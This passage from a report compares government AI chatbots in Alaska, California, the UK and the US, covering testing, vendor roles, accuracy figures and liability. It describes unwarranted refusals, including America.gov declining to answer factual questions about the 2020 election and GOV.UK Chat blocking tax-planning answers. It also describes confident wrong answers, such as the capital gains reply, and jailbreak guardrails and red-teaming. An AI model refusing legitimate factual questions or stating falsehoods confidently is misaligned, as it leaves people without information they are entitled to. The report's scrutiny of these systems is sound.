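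It also took a lot of staff time. Runyon reports that a first project commonly takes about 30 percent of each team member's time, which for a team of five or six equals 1.5 to 1.8 full-time employees. Martin told NBC News that 20 questions cost about 11 cents under one setup, so AVA could answer all 91 test questions for about 50 cents. But a person had to read every answer, and one test question could lead to several different conversations because AVA was designed to ask questions of its own. For example, a user who asked "Do I need to go to court?" would have to give details such as the type of probate and the value of the estate.

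Jeannie Sato, the court's director of access to justice services, said the full test took too long to run and evaluate. The team cut it to 16 questions, according to NBC, or 15, according to the podcast. These included questions AVA had previously got wrong, complicated questions, and basic ones the team expected to come up often.

The shorter list is much more likely to miss an error. Suppose AVA gets one in twenty probate questions wrong. If the testers drew their questions at random, the chance of catching at least one error would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ for *n* questions, which is about 99 percent for 91 questions but only 56 percent for 16. The court instead chose difficult questions, which makes the list better at catching known faults that come back but worse at finding new ones, because LawDroid had already been refining AVA against these questions.

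### The error the court would accept

Marz told NBC News that with AVA, "We need to be 100% accurate", and that this was really difficult with the technology. On other projects, the court releases a basic version and improves it later, and she jokes with her staff that they can't wait for a perfect system. She rejected that approach for probate because a person who acts on a wrong or incomplete answer could harm themselves, their family or the estate.

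The court released AVA even though it did not reach 100 percent. Neither NBC News nor *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026), which summarizes a webinar with Marz, reports a pass mark that AVA had to meet. The court changed what it expected of the tool. Marz had first wanted AVA to do what the court's human facilitators do, but she gave that up because she was not confident that a chatbot could.

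The released version has a narrower job. According to *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the Alaska Court System's Q&A page for users, AVA explains probate procedures, identifies forms and links to the pages it relied on. It does not tell people what to do in their case or review forms they have filled in. Users have to read and agree to a notice before asking their first question. The Q&A page warns that AVA may make mistakes and that users should check its answers against the linked pages.

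This resembles New York's second disclaimer, but it fits AVA better because the court did not promise that AVA would save people from reading its website, and every answer is meant to come with links that a user can check. Even so, Butler points out that people without a lawyer may not notice when an AI answer leaves out a step. Someone who reads the linked page to confirm what AVA said could easily stop at the sentence that matches and miss a deadline further down.

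The court keeps transcripts and may ask outside organizations to audit them and publish a report. It also tells users not to give their names, so, like New York, it could not warn people who had received a bad answer. If one of them filed the wrong form, the court would have to deal with a mistake its own assistant had encouraged. Marz said in the webinar that courts should generally treat a flawed filing as a sincere attempt, even when AI contributed to the confusion, and should correct people rather than punish them. That is a sensible policy for court clerks, but it does not give anyone a right to recover losses from a delay or an error.

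The Alaska Court System was still offering AVA on its website in May 2026.

### Cal Fire's chatbot and the wording of a question

California announced its chatbot, Ask CAL FIRE, on May 9, 2025, just before the peak of the wildfire season. In *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025), the governor's office promised "quick, reliable answers" from material already on Cal Fire's website, including the latest on fires larger than 10 acres. It also drew on Ready for Wildfire, the agency's preparedness site.

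Reporters at CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California, tried it in May and June. Their findings also appeared that July as The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025). The chatbot correctly answered basic questions about the agency and about which fires were active. It did worse on several others:

| Question | What the chatbot answered | What the reporters found |
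|---|---|---|
| What should I have in my evacuation kit? | A specific list of items | The list was available on the preparedness site |
| The same question with "go bag", "wildfire ready kit" or "fire preparedness kit" | A link to the preparedness site, sometimes after saying it was not sure | Two of these three terms were on that site |
| Is the Ranch Fire contained? | 50 percent contained, in the "latest" update, from June 10 | 85 percent contained; the answer was six days old |
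| Who issues evacuation orders? | Sometimes law enforcement, sometimes that it did not know | Law enforcement |
| Are there job openings at Cal Fire? | No | The state's job site showed two |

CalMatters wrote that none of the answers was incorrect, though some were out of date. That assessment is generous, at least for the job openings. The answer about the Ranch Fire included its date, so an attentive reader could have seen that it was old. But the fire covered 4,293 acres, and the governor's office had promised "near-real-time emergency information".

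The failure on the kit question was fairly clearly a search problem. One wording produced the list, so the chatbot could reach the information. With the other wordings, either the search ranked the right passage too low or a check rejected the passage as not supporting an answer. Cal Fire could have worked around this by adding more of the phrases people use to its pages. Citibot would normally be responsible for a general fix to the search or its thresholds.

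The cause of the old containment figure is less certain. Either Cal Fire's own page was out of date or Citibot's system held an old copy of it. *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blames the flow of data rather than AI and recommends automatic feeds from field crews to the public website. Those feeds would keep the page current, but a chatbot reading an old copy would still give the old figure.

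R Street also recommends vetted standard answers about emergency supplies, similar to those Alaska's lawyers wrote for probate. These work for questions about evacuation kits, whose contents rarely change, but not for questions about a fire's containment, which changes every day. R Street's essay traces the chatbot to Governor Gavin Newsom's 2023 order encouraging agencies to try generative AI, but Cal Fire told CalMatters that the project was independent of the order.

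### Cal Fire's replies and Citibot's silence

Issac Sanchez, Cal Fire's deputy chief of communications, answered for the chatbot. Before launch, he and a team of about four people tested it with questions they expected from the public. After launch, Cal Fire reviewed users' queries and worked on getting the chatbot to find the right answers. At least one answer improved. In early May the chatbot had no reply to "What can you help me with?", but by mid-June it could list the subjects it covered. Sanchez asked the public to "be patient". CalMatters quoted nobody from Citibot, so it is unclear what the company thought had gone wrong or what it was fixing.

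Citibot's marketing suggests that clients would have little to do. *Generative AI for Local Government* says that updating the client's website "seamlessly" keeps the chatbot current, and *Reimagine Government Services with the Power of AI* promises accurate answers without "extra work from staff". Yet a month after launch, Cal Fire's communications staff were reading queries and correcting results. Any assistant will need some checking, but an agency that believed the marketing might not have set aside staff to do it.

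Sanchez agreed that people could reasonably expect the chatbot to answer questions about evacuations. If a fire had no evacuation orders, he said, the chatbot should reply that there did not appear to be any. That reply would be dangerous if the chatbot's information were six days old. As with New York's cash rule, a failed search doesn't prove that there is nothing to find, and an evacuation order may be too recent to be in the index. For evacuations, replying "I'm not sure" with a link to the county sheriff is safer than saying confidently that there are no orders.

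In a later post that was online in August 2026, Cal Fire still promoted the chatbot for active incidents and preparedness, but told people to follow their county sheriff and local emergency office for evacuation orders. Procurement records from 2025 show that Cal Fire planned to keep the chatbot until at least 2027.

### What each agency did for itself

| Task | AVA | Ask CAL FIRE |
|---|---|---|
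| Writing the instructions | LawDroid, with changes after testing by the court and NCSC | Probably Citibot; no public account settles it |
| Choosing the documents | The court's legal team, which prepared approved answers | Two existing Cal Fire websites |
| Testing before launch | Court staff, with 91 questions and then about 16 | Sanchez and about four colleagues, with questions they expected |
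| Watching afterwards | The court keeps transcripts; LawDroid planned regular checks | Cal Fire staff review users' queries |
| Discovery of the known errors | Mostly the project team, before launch | Reporters, after launch |

Alaska did more of the integrator's work itself, and its testers found the imaginary law school before the public could. Cal Fire had a broader subject and information that changed by the hour, so it probably needed more testing than Alaska did, but it appears to have done less. The comparison is not entirely fair, because no newsroom has published tests of AVA like the ones CalMatters ran on Cal Fire's chatbot, and AVA may have errors that nobody has reported.

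Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies government use of AI, told CalMatters that an agency should set performance criteria before it chooses a vendor, and that an independent party should ideally write them. If the contract requires the chatbot to give the same answer to differently worded versions of a question, the vendor is responsible for fixing the "go bag" failure. If the agency thinks of that requirement only after signing, it may have to ask for the fix as a favor. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies public agencies' chatbots at the University at Albany, would also have members of the public try the chatbot before launch. People preparing to flee a fire might have typed "go bag" sooner than communications staff did.

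The model maker is missing from the table because it took no visible part in either project. OpenAI's GPT models were among those behind AVA's answers. Neither the governor's office nor CalMatters names the model behind Ask CAL FIRE, and even Citibot's customers can describe its product confusingly. When Denver launched a $165,000 Citibot assistant in 2024, the city's chief digital officer called it Amazon Web Services' chatbot platform, according to Axios' *Denver launches government info AI-powered chatbot* (2024). A customer that attributes its integrator's product to a cloud host may not know which company to ask about a change in the model.

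### When the model maker changes the model

A harmless instruction can start causing errors when the model version changes, as in the hypothetical city with the cash rule. Martin told NBC News that some models are very good at following rules while others are not. An instruction to use only the approved answers might therefore work well on one version and poorly on the next. An instruction to leave out condolences might make a naturally brief model sound cold.

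Martin, speaking before AVA launched, expected to make "regular checks" on it and perhaps to update its prompts or models as makers released new models and retired others. The revisions already on record followed wrong answers and complaints in testing, not a forced change of model. But the risk of such a change had grown during the delay. In February 2025 the court was comparing OpenAI's GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both makers had released newer generations by the time AVA opened to the public. Test results from one of the older models would be weak evidence of how AVA performed on a newer one.

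The choice of model can greatly affect a chatbot's accuracy. The Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that Beagle+ was about 70 percent accurate on GPT-3.5 and 90 percent on GPT-4, and reached 99 percent after its developers improved the retrieval, filtered responses and added legal review. But even a more accurate model can get questions wrong that the old one answered correctly. On a test of 100 questions, a rise from 70 to 90 correct could mean that the new model fixed all 30 old errors and made 10 new ones. The overall score shows only the net gain, so somebody has to compare the answers one by one to find any new errors.

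A small integrator has little power to prevent such changes, because it normally buys access on standard terms from the model's maker or a cloud host. At the price Martin quoted, 100,000 questions a year would bring in about $550, which is not enough to persuade a large model maker to keep an old version running for Alaska's probate courts. Citibot has more bargaining power because it claims to serve more than 200 governments, but it is still small compared with OpenAI or Amazon. If it moved all its customers to a new model on the same day, any new fault could reach many of them at once.

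The integrator can choose carefully from what the maker offers. Makers often sell a model both under a general name, which they can switch to a newer version, and as a dated version that stays fixed until they retire it. Choosing the dated version protects an assistant from unannounced upgrades, though not from retirement or from changes to a host's separate filters. An integrator can also read the maker's retirement announcements, test the replacement early and keep a second maker's model ready. LawDroid had already compared two makers, which made it easier to have a backup ready. Switching to the second maker's model would require the same tests as any other change of model.

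An integrator that ran a model with publicly available weights on its own servers could keep one version for as long as it liked, but it would have to pay for the servers and maintenance and handle security itself. That is hard to justify for a small company whose customers pay about half a cent a question for the model.

Notice of model changes is the most useful thing for an agency to request, but the integrator cannot supply it alone. LawDroid could promise the court several months' warning of a new model, but it could keep that promise only if its own supplier gave at least as much. For this reason, public buyers have begun to treat notice as a matter for the whole chain of contracts. Even with notice, the agency has to test the replacement model. Running AVA's short list of test questions on it would cost about nine cents, but Alaska's lawyers would still have to read the answers before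 the old model's retirement date.

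## GOV.UK Chat: an agency that acts as its own integrator

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, builds the national chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, with its own staff instead of hiring a company such as LawDroid or Citibot. GDS is therefore both the agency and the integrator, and it buys only the language models and the servers. A minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the House of Lords in October 2025 that civil servants were developing the chatbot entirely within GDS. She said that earlier versions had used OpenAI's models and that the current phase was evaluating Anthropic's Claude (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025).

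GDS made its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and then ran two public pilots, one on the web from 2024 and one in the GOV.UK phone app in October 2025. It opened the chatbot to all users of the app on March 26, 2026 without announcing it, and launched it officially on May 14. In those seven weeks more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that month, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). Users have to opt in to the chatbot. In August 2026 GDS still called it experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). People without a smartphone could not use it at launch, though GDS said it would explore a web version.

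### What the transparency record discloses

The fullest account of who controls what is *GOV.UK Chat*, a record that GDS's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published in October 2025. It follows the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing public-sector algorithmic tools. Central departments must complete the template for tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. Unlike New York's Local Law 35, which does not expressly require agencies to name subcontractors, the template has fields for each supplier's name, company number and role, and for how the department procured its help. It also has fields for the model version, the data, the tests, the risks and the route of appeal.

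With GDS's privacy notice and engineering posts, the record makes it possible to place every part:

| Part | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Interface | The GDS team that makes the GOV.UK app |
| Source pages | The departments that publish on GOV.UK |
| Search index | GDS, using an Amazon model called Titan to compare texts by meaning |
| System prompt and guardrails | GDS |
| Language model | Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4; GDS chose the version |
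| Servers | Amazon Web Services (AWS), through Bedrock, its service for running models |
| Log | GDS, which keeps questions and answers for 12 months |

The record gives the model's full identifier, which includes a date, May 14, 2025. GDS had therefore picked a fixed version, as any integrator can do to avoid unannounced upgrades. But in June 2026, after the public launch, the record still described a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, so investigators could no longer rely on it to identify the model behind the live service. The Cabinet Office, by contrast, updated the record of its own writing assistant in October 2025 when it changed models.

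Building in-house also left several groups involved. The tax authority, HMRC, writes the tax pages. One GDS team makes the app, and another, the Chat team, builds the chatbot. The Chat team is outside the program that runs GOV.UK, although the chatbot runs on that program's infrastructure. This affects whom engineers call when something breaks, and GDS's *Support GOV.UK Chat*, a page for engineers, refers them to a separate Google document for the differences. But DSIT names one post, the Director of Products and Services, as the senior responsible owner. This is close to Thompson's proposal for a named overseer, though one director covers all the parts.

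### From a question to an answer

In May 2026, testers asked the live chatbot whether capital gains tax, a tax on the increase in an asset's value, would be due if someone gave a house to their sister.

The software first searches the question for patterns that match common forms of personal data, such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. A string of 16 digits, for instance, looks like a card number. If the software finds a match, it rejects the question and tells the user. A name or a street address has no fixed pattern and could get through. The tax question matches none of the patterns, so the software stores it and sends it on.

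An input guardrail then uses the language model to check whether the question is a jailbreak, meaning an attempt to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful answer. The model returns only pass or fail, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS calls the next step question routing. The model sorts the question by intent, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a genuine question about guidance, and picks a response strategy from a fixed set. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it.

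For a genuine question, the software searches GDS's index, which holds only about 100,000 of GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages. GDS removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, and others it considers unsuitable for a chatbot. Anyone can check which types remain, because GDS's *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?* points to the configuration file that lists them, and most of the code is public. New York never published such a list. A notable omission from GDS's index is HMRC's manuals, the detailed guidance for tax officers, as Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out.

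GDS splits the remaining pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages, about seven a page. Titan turns each passage and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The search then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This should help with the "go bag" problem that Cal Fire's chatbot had, since phrases with the same meaning get similar numbers. A second step moves current and more relevant types of document up the search results.

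When a department publishes or changes a page, GOV.UK's publishing system automatically sends the new text to the chatbot's index, which removes most of the delay before a correction reaches the chatbot. But if an update causes an error that the programmers did not anticipate, the software discards the update, according to GDS's *Message Queue consumption*. It does not try again, on the reasoning that a developer will have to fix the code first. Until someone does so and reloads the page, the index could still hold the old text.

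The model now receives the question, the passages with their page descriptions and headings, and GDS's system prompt, which includes instructions to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and to ignore what it learned in training. A model can fail to follow such instructions, as Alaska's imaginary law school showed. If the passages cover only part of the question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and points the user to the most relevant guidance. If they don't support an answer, or the question is out of scope, it declines.

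An output guardrail then sends the draft answer back to a language model with a numbered list of rules, and the model returns the numbers of any rules the draft breaks. GDS says the rules cover, for example, personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. DSIT adds tone and quality. Neither describes checking the draft against the retrieved passages at this stage, as the support score does in Chaturvedi and colleagues' design. A wrong answer about capital gains tax could therefore pass every check GDS has described, as long as it was polite and contained no personal data.

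GDS added this guardrail after testers in 2024 exposed problems that its engineers did not think better prompts could solve. They considered a separate check for each rule but chose a single combined one, partly to meet the pilot date. GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024) records the choice, the rejected options and the expected failures, including inappropriate messages getting through. It describes those failures as "acceptable in a closed pilot". Ojewale and colleagues want audit trails to include this sort of human decision, which agencies rarely publish.

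Finally, the user sees the answer with links to the pages it is based on and a reminder to check them. The process took an average of 10.7 seconds in testing. Users liked seeing the beginning of an answer while the model was still writing the rest, and GDS is considering whether to offer this. But the output guardrail checks only finished answers, so GDS would first have to redesign some of its safety checks.

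### What "90 percent accurate" means

GDS evaluates the chatbot in three ways. Automated tests run it on sets of questions that each have an "ideal answer", and another language model marks the results. Specialists from GDS and other departments also read and score real conversations. In live use, software flags possible problems for a person to review. The monitoring method is not public. GDS describes *govuk-chat-monitoring* in a single line, as a private code repository "used to identify unintended responses".

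The automated tests measure factual precision and factual recall, among other things. Precision usually means the share of an answer's statements that are correct, and recall means the share of the ideal answer's facts that it includes. For example, the live chatbot gave Which?, the British consumer organization, an answer about rental income that made five correct points, counting each reporting limit separately: rent is taxable, the first £1,000 is tax-free, the two reporting limits are £2,500 and £10,000, and new landlords must register by October 5. It left out three others, about choosing between the £1,000 allowance and actual expenses, about mortgage interest, and about new digital reporting rules. If the ideal answer consisted of those eight points, the precision would be 5/5, or 100 percent, and the recall 5/8, or about 63 percent.

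In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS reported that accuracy had risen from 76 percent, its "earliest benchmark", to 90 percent across all topics. This headline measure is stricter than precision alone, because assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only some parts of a question, so the landlord's answer might well have been counted as inaccurate.

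GDS credits the rise to its data scientists and to better models, but it has not separated their effects. Between the pilots, it switched to a model from a different company and added clarifying questions. It has not said which pilot, if either, the 76 percent comes from, or whether both scores are based on the same questions. Its test sets are not public, so nobody outside GDS can repeat the comparison.

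The 90 percent accuracy rate covers only questions that the chatbot answered. It answered 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the two rates apply to the same questions, then of every 100 questions within its scope, about 79 got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate one and 12 got none.

The number of inaccurate answers can be estimated from these rates, but only with assumptions:

| Period | Questions | Assumptions | Inaccurate answers |
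|---|---|---|---|
| Web pilot, 10,136 users | 23,838 | Every question got an answer, and 76 percent of the answers were accurate | About 5,700 |
| App pilot, 641 users | 1,338 in scope, out of 2,670 | 88 percent answered, and 90 percent of those accurate | About 120 |
| First seven weeks in the app, 7,800 users | 15,000 | Half in scope, as in the app pilot, with the same rates | About 660 |

The estimate for the web pilot is the weakest and is probably too high, because some questions got no answer and the 76 percent figure may be older than the pilot. The last estimate would double to about 1,320 if every question had been in scope. That gives a range of 13 to 27 inaccurate answers a day, from a service that GDS had not yet advertised. Many of these would be incomplete answers that did little harm, but the published figures don't show how many.

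The survey results call for more caution than the accuracy score. GDS reported that 73 percent of app users found the chatbot useful and 64 percent were satisfied. It analyzed only 45 survey responses from the app pilot, so those percentages would correspond to 33 and 29 people. With so few responses, the 73 percent figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points, even if the people who replied were typical of the 641.

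### Tests by outsiders

The question about the house came from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot replied that no capital gains tax would be due. But tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe tax on a house that had risen in price. The group also asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay their winter fuel payment, a heating benefit. The chatbot began with a confident no, which is right only if the person's total taxable income, not just the pension, stays within £35,000. It then suggested checking the threshold, but someone who stopped at the first line would have missed that.

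The group got a good answer about tax on bank interest but found that accuracy on tax questions was below 90 percent. It acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than GDS's. The two results are compatible because accuracy on one topic can be lower than accuracy across all topics. Tax was among the subjects people asked about most after the soft launch. Think Digital Partners (2026) relayed a report in The Times that the tax expert Dan Neidle had also found misleading answers, about capital gains and the income limits for tax-free childcare.

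The chatbot repeatedly refused to tell a Which? tester how to reduce inheritance tax, even when the tester rephrased the question. In one refusal, it said its draft answer might have been unclear, misleading or a form of professional advice. The guardrails blocked answers about tax planning but let through the wrong answer about the house.

Neither tester could tell why an answer was wrong. GDS probably could, because it keeps each question and answer for a year, along with details of the model's individual responses. Its software also links each answer to the passages used to produce it, which would show whether the search or the model had failed. Repairing the fault is harder, because the chatbot covers too many topics for GDS to fix answers to particular questions one by one, and GDS has ruled that out. Alaska's lawyers could rewrite a single approved answer about probate, but GDS has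 to improve the search or the prompt in general, or HMRC has to make its page clearer.

The Open Data Institute, a London nonprofit, has published the kind of test set that GDS keeps private. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs generated by software from GOV.UK's pages. The researchers put the questions to 11 language models and measured whether the answers were factual, how often each model declined to answer and how wordy it was. Small models and models with public weights were competitive with the rest, and the institute concluded that governments should avoid depending on a single supplier. It also found that quality varied widely. A model could do well on average and still give some very poor answers, which makes it hard to trust any particular answer.

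Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* presented this as a warning about chatbots in general. The institute tested language models, but not GOV.UK Chat, which adds retrieval and guardrails to one. Those additions make it plausible that, as GDS claims, its chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but the institute's results don't confirm it. Running the publicly available questions through GOV.UK Chat would be a useful next step, although the score might overstate how well the chatbot performs in practice, because questions written by software are probably tidier than what people type into a phone.

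### Hosting that keeps the maker out

Claude runs on Bedrock in AWS accounts that GDS controls. According to GDS's privacy notice, *GOV.UK Chat*, Anthropic has no access to the questions, the retrieved text or the answers, because it trains the model separately and the trained model then runs inside GDS's account. The Cabinet Office's *Assist* describes a similar arrangement for a drafting tool for about 6,500 government communicators, which also uses Claude on Bedrock. According to the Cabinet Office, an AWS "escrow account" guarantees that Anthropic never receives the tool's data. Requests and answers stay within AWS, and the Cabinet Office says Amazon does not receive them for training models either.

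This is valuable protection for people who ask a government about their debts, illnesses or immigration status, but it also prevents the model maker from noticing failures. Suppose Claude tended to drop one condition from tax rules that have two. GDS could see the wrong answers but would need Anthropic to retrain the model. Anthropic, which cannot see the British traffic, would learn of the problem only if GDS reported it. Neither transparency record mentions a duty to do so.

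The separation may also be less complete in practice than the privacy notice suggests. GDS's guide to the guardrails, last updated in April 2026, tells engineers investigating a problem to copy the prompts into the "Anthropic workbench", Anthropic's online testing tool. Whatever they paste there leaves the Bedrock arrangement. The guide's template includes a question, but the guide doesn't specify whether it may come from a real user. Pasting a real user's question would be hard to reconcile with the promise that Anthropic sees no user data, though it might also be how Anthropic first learned of a fault.

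### What the AI Security Institute and Anthropic tested

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses, red-teamed the chatbot before its release. A separate security check, common for British government systems, also included jailbreak attempts. DSIT reported that the system proved resilient overall in both exercises, but that neither could guarantee every attack would fail.

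Users made 508 jailbreak attempts during the two pilots, and GDS reported that the guardrails stopped all of them. If each attempt had the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no success would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁸, which is below 5 percent when *p* is above about 0.6 percent. The true rate is probably lower than 1 in 170 for attempts like these, though skilled attackers might do better. GDS did not explain how it identified the 508 attempts, and the count may leave out successful attacks that the system did not recognize.

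Accounts of Anthropic's role differ somewhat. According to the transparency record, the company gave general advice on using its products and some engineering support. In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that GDS had worked with AISI and Anthropic on the guardrails and red-teaming. Anthropic may therefore have helped design checks, but it cannot see their results in live use.

She also said that "independent evaluation" had assessed how effective the chatbot was, but she did not name the evaluator. AISI is independent of GDS's engineers but belongs to the same department. Its published role concerned safety and misuse, and expertise in jailbreaks does not necessarily qualify someone to judge answers about capital gains tax. The specialists GDS borrowed from other departments were better placed to judge such answers, but GDS has not published their results by topic.

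### The prompts, the contract and the user's loss

GDS made most of the chatbot's code public but withheld the prompts. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2025) gives two reasons. GDS's tests had shown that the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage, and the prompts contain inflammatory examples of what the chatbot must not write, which could embarrass GDS. The first reason is strong. But the private material came to about 80 kilobytes, enough for roughly 13,000 words, and it contains the instructions an outsider would need to tell a bad instruction from a model error. GDS could show these instructions to an auditor in confidence.

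Even less is public about the supply contract. DSIT gives the procurement procedure as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle" and does not explain the phrase. When a member of the Lords asked what ethical and legal assessment had preceded the award of the contract to Anthropic, the minister's reply gave no contract terms, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). British departments publish details of contracts above £12,000, including the winning supplier, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). But GDS gets Claude through Bedrock, so the important terms may be in a contract with AWS instead. It is not publicly clear how much notice GDS would get before its model version was withdrawn, or whether anyone promised to help with a persistent error.

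The public terms leave users with the risk. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025) makes users "responsible for checking the accuracy" of the answers. The wider terms in GDS's *GOV.UK app* also apply, and they exclude liability for lost income, benefits and savings, even if GDS was negligent and could have foreseen the loss. GDS remains liable for death or injury through negligence, for fraudulent misrepresentation, and for anything else that the law does not allow it to exclude.

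As in New York, these terms clash with how the government promoted the service. The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised "clear, reliable answers instantly". GDS (2024) reported that some users in early tests overestimated the chatbot's accuracy because of the GOV.UK brand. After a redesign, just under 80 percent of participants understood that it could be wrong.

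A taxpayer who gave away a house on the chatbot's advice would still owe the tax, and perhaps a penalty. Which? explains that HMRC can be bound by its own wrong advice only if the advice was clear and unconditional, the taxpayer reasonably relied on it and is worse off as a result, and collecting the tax would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. Which? considers this unlikely to help the chatbot's users, because the chatbot repeatedly tells them to check the official guidance.

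The transparency template offers no other route. In the field for appeals, DSIT wrote that the tool neither makes decisions nor assists with them. That is true of benefits decisions, but the person with the house also made a decision. The complaints procedure in the privacy notice covers only the handling of personal data, and the app's feedback button comes with no promise of a remedy.

GDS is better placed than New York or Alaska to warn people, though. Users sign in, and a code links each person's questions into a conversation history, which the app keeps for 90 days. In principle, GDS could search its log for the wrong answer about gifts and put a correction in the history of everyone who received it. Neither the privacy notice nor the terms mention such corrections.

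## America.gov: answers that changed within a day

The White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for questions about the whole federal government, on the morning of September 29, 2026. At first it gave correct answers that contradicted President Donald Trump on the 2020 election and several other subjects. Within hours it was refusing to answer some of the same questions. By the following afternoon the answers had returned, disappeared again for some users and returned once more. Unlike New York's chatbot, which had given wrong answers, America.gov stopped giving correct ones, and it is unclear why.

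The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing and property agency, operates America.gov, and the National Design Studio built it, according to Scribner's *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (2026). The Studio is a White House team of design and technology specialists. Trump created it in August 2025 to make federal services easier to use and better looking (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, leads it in the new post of Chief Design Officer.

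Gebbia told CNBC that the site runs on two models, Google's Gemini and Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. GSA is the agency, the Studio is the integrator, and Google and xAI are the model makers. The chatbot draws on about 29,000 government websites.

At the launch, Gebbia said the chatbot was "trained specifically on one official source of truth", the US government. His description fits retrieval better than training, since Gemini and Grok were trained on a far wider range of text. The site also promises that third parties never influence the accuracy of its answers, although models from two private companies generate them.

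### What the executive order assigns

At the launch, Trump signed an executive order about the site, numbered 14432 according to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026). FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026) reports that the order directs the head of GSA, the Studio and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set up America.gov as "the single point of entry" for covered online services. The three must also connect it to Login.gov, the government's sign-in service.

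OMB, which oversees federal budgets and management, has 90 days, until December 28, to tell agencies how to connect their services to America.gov. Agencies must then connect any online service with more than 100,000 users a year. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, lists the exceptions: tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. The order also forbids the site to create "a centralized Federal system of records" on Americans.

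These duties concern building the site and connecting services to it. Neither Stan nor FedScoop mentions a duty to correct wrong answers, keep a log or announce changes to the chatbot's instructions. The Studio and GSA divide their work on Login.gov more clearly. Konkel (2026) reports in *GSA taps White House design team to revamp Login.gov* that the Studio helps with the redesign while GSA decides which changes to make. If America.gov worked the same way, GSA would decide on any edit to the chatbot's system prompt. But the Studio's engineers had just built the chatbot and probably had the access to change it themselves on launch day.

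### The timeline

Several newsrooms happened to ask similar questions at different hours. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) collected results from Axios staff in several states. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) tracked answers to a question about grocery prices through launch day. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026), a story from the news agency AFP, compared answers from the two days. Times are Eastern.

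| When | What users got | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, September 29, morning | Grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025 | Legum |
| Tuesday, during the launch event | No widespread fraud had changed the 2020 result. Then, while Trump was still speaking, refusals of "political questions" | Associated Press, relayed by Stan |
| Tuesday, by 12:46 p.m. | Refusals of some political questions | Scribner |
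| Tuesday afternoon | A refusal of the question about grocery prices | Legum |
| Tuesday evening | Answers to this kind of question again | Legum |
| Wednesday, about 9:15 a.m. | Refusals about the 2020 winner, the January 6 attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace | Lotz |
| Wednesday morning | The same refusals for an editor in New Jersey, but "Biden won" for a colleague in Arkansas | Lotz |
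| Wednesday, no hour given | A refusal about election fraud, but a correction of Trump's claim about record inflation | The Straits Times |
| Wednesday, 4:47 p.m. | Answers on the election, January 6 and Obama, much as at launch | Lotz |

The refusal Lotz received on Wednesday morning read, in part, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." Election results are a matter of official record, not commentary, and the chatbot had been citing such records the day before.

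The White House told Axios that the site would "continue to be updated" to give Americans the most accurate and reliable federal information, but it neither confirmed nor denied that anybody had changed the chatbot's instructions. GSA did not immediately respond to a request for information about the guardrails. Lotz also asked the chatbot, which replied that it could not share its internal instructions. Even a fuller reply would have been poor evidence, because a model can produce a made-up account of its own configuration.

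### Four explanations

Experts told Lotz that several causes were plausible and that nobody could identify the right one without knowing how the site was configured. But each cause should leave a different pattern, so the timeline can still provide evidence against some of them.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Fit with the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited the system prompt or a guardrail | A sudden change on related questions, for nearly everyone, until the next edit | Good for Tuesday. Wednesday's mixed answers need something more |
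| Chance near a refusal threshold | Mixed answers at any hour, but only on borderline questions | Good for Wednesday morning, poor for Tuesday |
| Gemini and Grok behave differently | Two recurring kinds of response, mixed from the start | Possible for Wednesday. For Tuesday, someone must have changed which model got the questions |
| Stored answers | The same response to the same wording for up to two hours | Can spread or prolong a change but cannot start one |

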